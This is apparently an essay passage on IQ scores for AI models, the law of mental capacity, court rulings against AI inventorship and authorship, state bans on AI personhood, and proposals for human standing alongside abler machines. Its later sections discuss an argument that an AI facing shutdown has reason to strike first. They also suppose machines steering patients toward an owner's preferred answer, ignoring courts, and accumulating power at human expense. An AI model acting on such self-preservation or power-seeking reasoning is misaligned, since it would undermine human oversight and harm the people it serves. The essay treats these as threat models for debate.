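It is tempting to say that such a machine has an IQ of 200, or 1,000. The first number means very little and the second means nothing, because the scale ranks people against other people. A score of 200 is this many standard deviations above the mean:

(200 − 100) ÷ 15 = 6.67

On a bell-shaped curve, about one person in 76 billion lies that far out, and only about 8 billion people are alive.

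| IQ score | Share of people who score at least this high |
|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 195 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 200 | 1 in 76 billion |

The scale therefore has no people left to rank above about 195. In practice the limit is much lower, because a norming sample of 2,020 people would contain only about three with scores above 145. If a machine outperforms everyone, its rank shows only that it came first.

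Adding machines to the norming sample would make things worse. Suppose the publisher tested the same 2,020 people along with 200,000 copies of a model that beat all of them. The people would make up the bottom 1 percent, and even the best of them would score no more than about 65, the same score as the woman who refused gallbladder surgery. With fewer copies, the human scores would be higher. A human's rank in a mixed population would therefore depend on how many copies a company could afford to run.

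### What IQ tests given to AI models show

VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) describes a website, AI IQ, that estimated the IQ of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 136 in May 2026. The site bases its scores on models' results on 12 technical benchmarks, not on an IQ test. It converts each result to an IQ using curves it calibrated by hand, then averages four groups of results. Another site, TrackingAI, gives models the puzzles from the Mensa Norway test, and two of them had reached 145.

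More than 60 million people would score 136 or higher on an IQ test, and surely none of them can answer questions on as many subjects as GPT-5.5. A model's score can also depend heavily on which puzzles it gets. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that GPT-4o, an older model, scored 95 on the public Mensa test and 64 on a private one. One likely reason is that its training data contained the public puzzles or others like them. A clinician would consider diagnosing intellectual disability in a person who scored 64, yet GPT-4o could explain gallbladder surgery in dozens of languages.

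A single intelligence test score is useful for people because those who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the others. The abilities of AI models are less closely connected. In *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, Petrova (2026) reports research in which models did remarkably well on verbal questions but struggled with visual and numerical ones, so an average score would not accurately describe either result.

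Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the whole practice, and compare it to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The device may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Their argument uses a standard model of how a trait produces the answer to one test question:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

The loading is how strongly the trait affects the answer. Psychologists estimate it from human answers, so the score measures the same trait in another group only if that group has the same baseline and loading. Repeating digits backwards is a fair test of a person's working memory because people can hold only a few digits in mind. A computer program can store a million digits without any reasoning, so a perfect score is little evidence of how well it reasons.

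This means that someone has to show that a human test measures intelligence in models, not that models lack it. Evidence from other human tests is discouraging. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behavior in realistic tasks, and some correlated negatively with that behavior.

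IQ scores for AI do at least show rapid improvement, since AI IQ put the leading model of October 2023 at only about 75. The results in diagnosis and physics are much better evidence of the size of the gap between machines and humans, because the researchers tested the task itself, as the functional approach does with people.

### Capable machines without legal capacity

A system that can solve 49 of 50 research problems in physics still cannot own property. It has neither legal standing nor legal agency, as the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities uses those terms for people.

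The computer scientist Stephen Thaler spent years trying to have his AI systems legally recognized as inventors and authors. He applied for patents that named his system DABUS as the inventor. An American appeals court rejected this in 2022 because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be a human being, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in 2023. Thaler also tried to register copyright in a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", which he said another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, had made on its own (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

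A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Thaler in 2025, holding that an author must be human. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes that the Copyright Act does not define "author", but the court relied partly on the rest of the statute, which measures the length of copyright by the author's life and lets a surviving spouse inherit it. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create* (2026) points out that the justices could still take up the question in a later case.

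None of these rulings depended on how inventive or artistic the machine was. Thaler would still have lost if his machine had made a better picture. Similarly, having a higher IQ than a neighbour does not entitle a person to make decisions about the neighbour's surgery.

Several US states have banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a statute that also covers animals and environmental features, and North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's governor signed a similar law in 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted four such laws in September, and bills in 12 states since 2022. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A Missouri bill,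 summarised in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from being anyone's spouse.

State laws that deny AI personhood have little immediate effect, because AI systems already had no legal rights. Their main purpose is to stop judges from recognising any. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports another motive, the fear that companies would blame a legally independent machine for harm they had caused. On the question of ability, Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, said that if a donkey could speak, "that does not make the donkey a human".

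Intelligence is not enough for legal capacity, and it is not always necessary either. Corporations have no minds, yet they own property, sign contracts and pay fines.

An AI system could probably pass the English functional test for a decision about gallbladder surgery, since it can explain the operation, remember the facts, compare the options and state a choice. It still has no legal capacity, so the functional test applies only to people who already have standing. They have that standing because they are human, which looks awkwardly like the status approach.

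A rule based on IQ took decisions about their own lives away from people such as Carrie Buck, whereas a rule that all humans have standing takes nothing from any human. The second rule also holds however capable machines become. Whether it wrongs machines depends on whether they have interests of their own, which an intelligence test cannot show.

### A patient whose adviser is a machine

Suppose the surgeon who wanted to remove the woman's gallbladder develops a rare blood cancer. An AI system recommends an unusual sequence of drugs and estimates that it would give him an 80 percent chance of surviving five years, compared with 55 percent on the standard treatment. The system has drawn on thousands of measurements, and no doctor can follow the calculation. He chooses the standard treatment because the other would keep him in hospital for most of a year, and he wants to spend that year with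 his grandchildren.

In England nobody may override his decision. An assessor must presume that he has capacity, and a court could not find that he lacks it, even if he had misunderstood the statistics, because he has no impairment of the mind or brain. Since the law requires such an impairment, nearly every adult is protected from a finding of incapacity, however far machines advance.

Suppose the cancer then spreads to his brain and his doctors have reason to assess his capacity. He would need to understand the salient details: what each treatment involves, how long he would be in hospital, the main side effects and his chances. He would have to know the figures of 80 and 55 percent, but not how the machine arrived at them. Patients already consent to operations under general anaesthetic, although scientists do not fully understand how general anaesthetics work.

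The Mental Capacity Act refers to reasonably foreseeable consequences, but under Lord Stephens's limit, courts may not demand more foresight than people of full capacity show. Machines do not have legal capacity, so, unlike Wikler's enhanced majority, they are not in the comparison group. A machine that could foresee 500 consequences of each treatment would therefore not raise the standard. Machine performance does not change the impairment requirement either, as long as clinicians define normal functioning by testing humans.

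The woman with an IQ of 65 would have to understand the same short list. On the invented scale used for the lease, she could follow 6 connected terms, an ordinary adult 15, and the machine 1,000. The machine is 994 terms ahead of her and 985 ahead of the ordinary adult, and no plausible rule would treat those gaps differently. On the comparative view, neither the woman nor the ordinary adult may decide. To keep his own right to refuse, the surgeon would need to argue that ability above a threshold is enough, and that argument also protects the woman whenever she understands the decision.

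A patient whose capacity is being assessed may benefit from the machine, because an assessor could use it to explain the operation in pictures in twenty different ways. But the machine could also steer her towards the answer its owner preferred, and she would have trouble noticing, as would the surgeon.

The rule that disbelieving one's doctors does not in itself prove incapacity becomes harder to maintain as machines become more accurate. A patient has good grounds to doubt a system with an 83 percent success rate, because it is wrong about one time in six. If a later system were wrong once in 10,000 cases, an assessor might treat a patient's doubt as a sign that he could not use or weigh the information. Judges could resist this by asking only whether he understands what the machine predicts and how reliable it has been. He could still refuse treatment because he cares more about this year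 than about the next five.

Under a disability-neutral test such as Ireland's, the surgeon's capacity could be in question even with a healthy brain. The result for this decision would be the same, because he understands its salient details. His capacity would be in doubt only for decisions whose salient details he could not understand.

### When no human can follow the decision

Medical facts put some limit on how complicated a treatment decision has to be. Pensions, insurance and leases have no such limit, because people and machines write the terms. Suppose AI agents negotiate these contracts with one another, and a pension comes to depend on 4,000 connected terms that change every hour, while the best human lawyer could perhaps follow 60.

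Under the English Act, an unimpaired adult could still sign. The woman with an IQ of 65 could lose the power to sign, even though she would understand the pension almost as well as everyone else. Under a neutral test, nobody would have capacity to sign. General Comment No. 1's reading of Article 12 would let everyone sign, with whatever support they could get. English law and the Committee would preserve the power to sign, but it would be of little use to people who could not tell a good pension from a ruinous one.

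Guardianship would not solve this either. A court appoints a guardian to make decisions that another person cannot make, but no human guardian would understand the pension. A machine might understand it, but it cannot be a guardian unless it is a legal person. In practice, a court would appoint a human who followed a machine's advice, and the formal rule that humans decide for humans would obscure the fact that the machine was really deciding.

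Humans would have an advantage over Wikler's minority, because no voter can read the 4,000-term pension, whereas his enhanced majority could vote for complicated leases that suited most voters. Legislators who answer to voters therefore have a strong reason to ban the pension or require a version with a handful of terms. People could use a simple pension without understanding the machinery behind it, as farmers once used Newton's coins, as long as someone they trusted could check it.

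A ban on contracts that citizens cannot understand depends on legislators noticing the problem and on the country being able to bear the loss of business to countries without a ban. Officials might also have to ask a machine whether the simple version of a contract was an honest summary. The limit to salient information is the most useful of the existing protections, but it currently restricts only what an assessor may ask of the person signing. It would need to become a duty on whoever designs the contract.

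### Proposals for human standing

Writers on AI have proposed several relationships between humans and much abler machines, and they differ mainly in how much power humans keep.

In his 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about whether robots share human values and more about whether robots and humans live under the same law. Humans could then keep their savings and contracts, as retired people do now even though younger people are more productive. Legal equality of this kind suits property better than votes. AI Frontiers notes that a single company could create a very large number of digital persons, so 60 million copies of one model would win every election in a country with 50 million voters.

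Wardship is the most obvious alternative. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, suggested in 2025 that developers should give AI something like a mother's instincts. He reasoned that a mother and her baby are the only good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. A baby influences its mother, but it cannot refuse an operation or choose where to live. If the comparison holds, humans would be safe but have about as much legal agency as Anna F. That may be better than the outcomes Hinton fears, but humans would lose much more than Wikler's argument required, since he considered paternalism only in some circumstances.

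The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for giving advanced AI systems some rights, including the rights to own property and make contracts. According to AI Frontiers, they think a machine with property would have something to lose, so courts could hold it accountable by fining it or cutting off its access to computing power, whether or not it was conscious. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they also use game theory to argue that an AI system without rights has reason to strike first, because humans may switch it off at any time. Contracts would let each side gain more from continued trade than from attack.

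The argument for giving machines legal rights works only while humans have something the machines would buy. Those rights could also help a machine accumulate wealth and political influence at human expense, and could let its developer escape liability. AI Frontiers argues that today's language models probably should not be legal persons, but would leave the question open for later systems.

How a legislature justified AI rights would matter for humans too. If it gave machines legal capacity because that was useful, as with corporations, human standing could remain unchanged. But if it gave them capacity as a reward for intelligence, someone could ask why the least intelligent humans have legal standing. Assessors may not demand more foresight from a person than people of full capacity have, so judges would also have to make clear that machines do not count among those people.

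*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even without a hostile machine or a single breakthrough. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As machines take over these roles, each company or government department has a reason to rely on them and needs people less. Every adult could keep full legal capacity throughout, yet be able to control less and less by using it.

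Laws against AI personhood would not prevent this, because a machine can manage money and draft contracts for a company that is already a legal person. AI Frontiers notes that the new laws do not settle whether AI agents could run a corporation themselves.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this type and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The results of 2026 show no interruption so far. The scenarios also assume that people would let their influence decline without changing course, which is less certain. Oklahoma's vote of 94 to 2 shows that legislators can act quickly when AI alarms them. But they acted on marriage and personhood, which are easy to picture, and a slow loss of influence over pensions and public offices is harder to notice or to vote against.

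### Who would enforce the rules?

A sceptic could reply that all these rules are irrelevant. A right to refuse treatment protects a patient only while someone is able and willing to enforce it, and a powerful enough machine could ignore every court. AI Frontiers concedes that such a machine might gather wealth and power without legal status.

The sceptic can cite Carrie Buck's case, where a hearing and two appeals did not help her because no one with power wanted to protect her. Legal procedure that failed to stop a hospital superintendent in Virginia would hardly stop a machine that outwitted every human.

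Hanson argues that machines would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and would weaken it if they robbed humans. This is not very reassuring, because a powerful group can exclude a class of people from its law and still benefit from it. Virginia's slaveholders relied on an elaborate law of property and contract among themselves for two centuries while denying its protection to the people they enslaved. Machines could tell humans apart from themselves at least as easily as the slaveholders could tell whom to exclude.

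Humans can also enforce their rights by withholding what others need from them, as when workers strike, customers leave or soldiers refuse orders. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this power declines as machines replace people, so it would be weakest when machines outperform humans the most. The sceptic is therefore right that no rule about capacity can protect humans from machines that obey neither people nor law.

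In another possible future, machines do what their owners tell them. The threat to the surgeon's choice then comes from a company or a government, and courts have long experience of restraining both. If developers succeed in building machines that obey the law, the content of the law will matter more than ever. Under the comparative view, a perfectly law-abiding machine would be acting correctly in taking over everyone's medical decisions. Under the threshold view, the same machine would explain the treatment, make sure the patient understood the main risks, and then accept his refusal.

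The objection also treats two questions as one: whether a rule is justified and whether anyone will follow it. Virginia relied on Holmes's opinion for decades, but that did not make it right. The reasons for respecting the surgeon's decision and the woman's do not depend on who is strongest, but whether anyone acts on them does. People who want the rule to last would therefore have to secure it while human courts can still make companies and machines comply.
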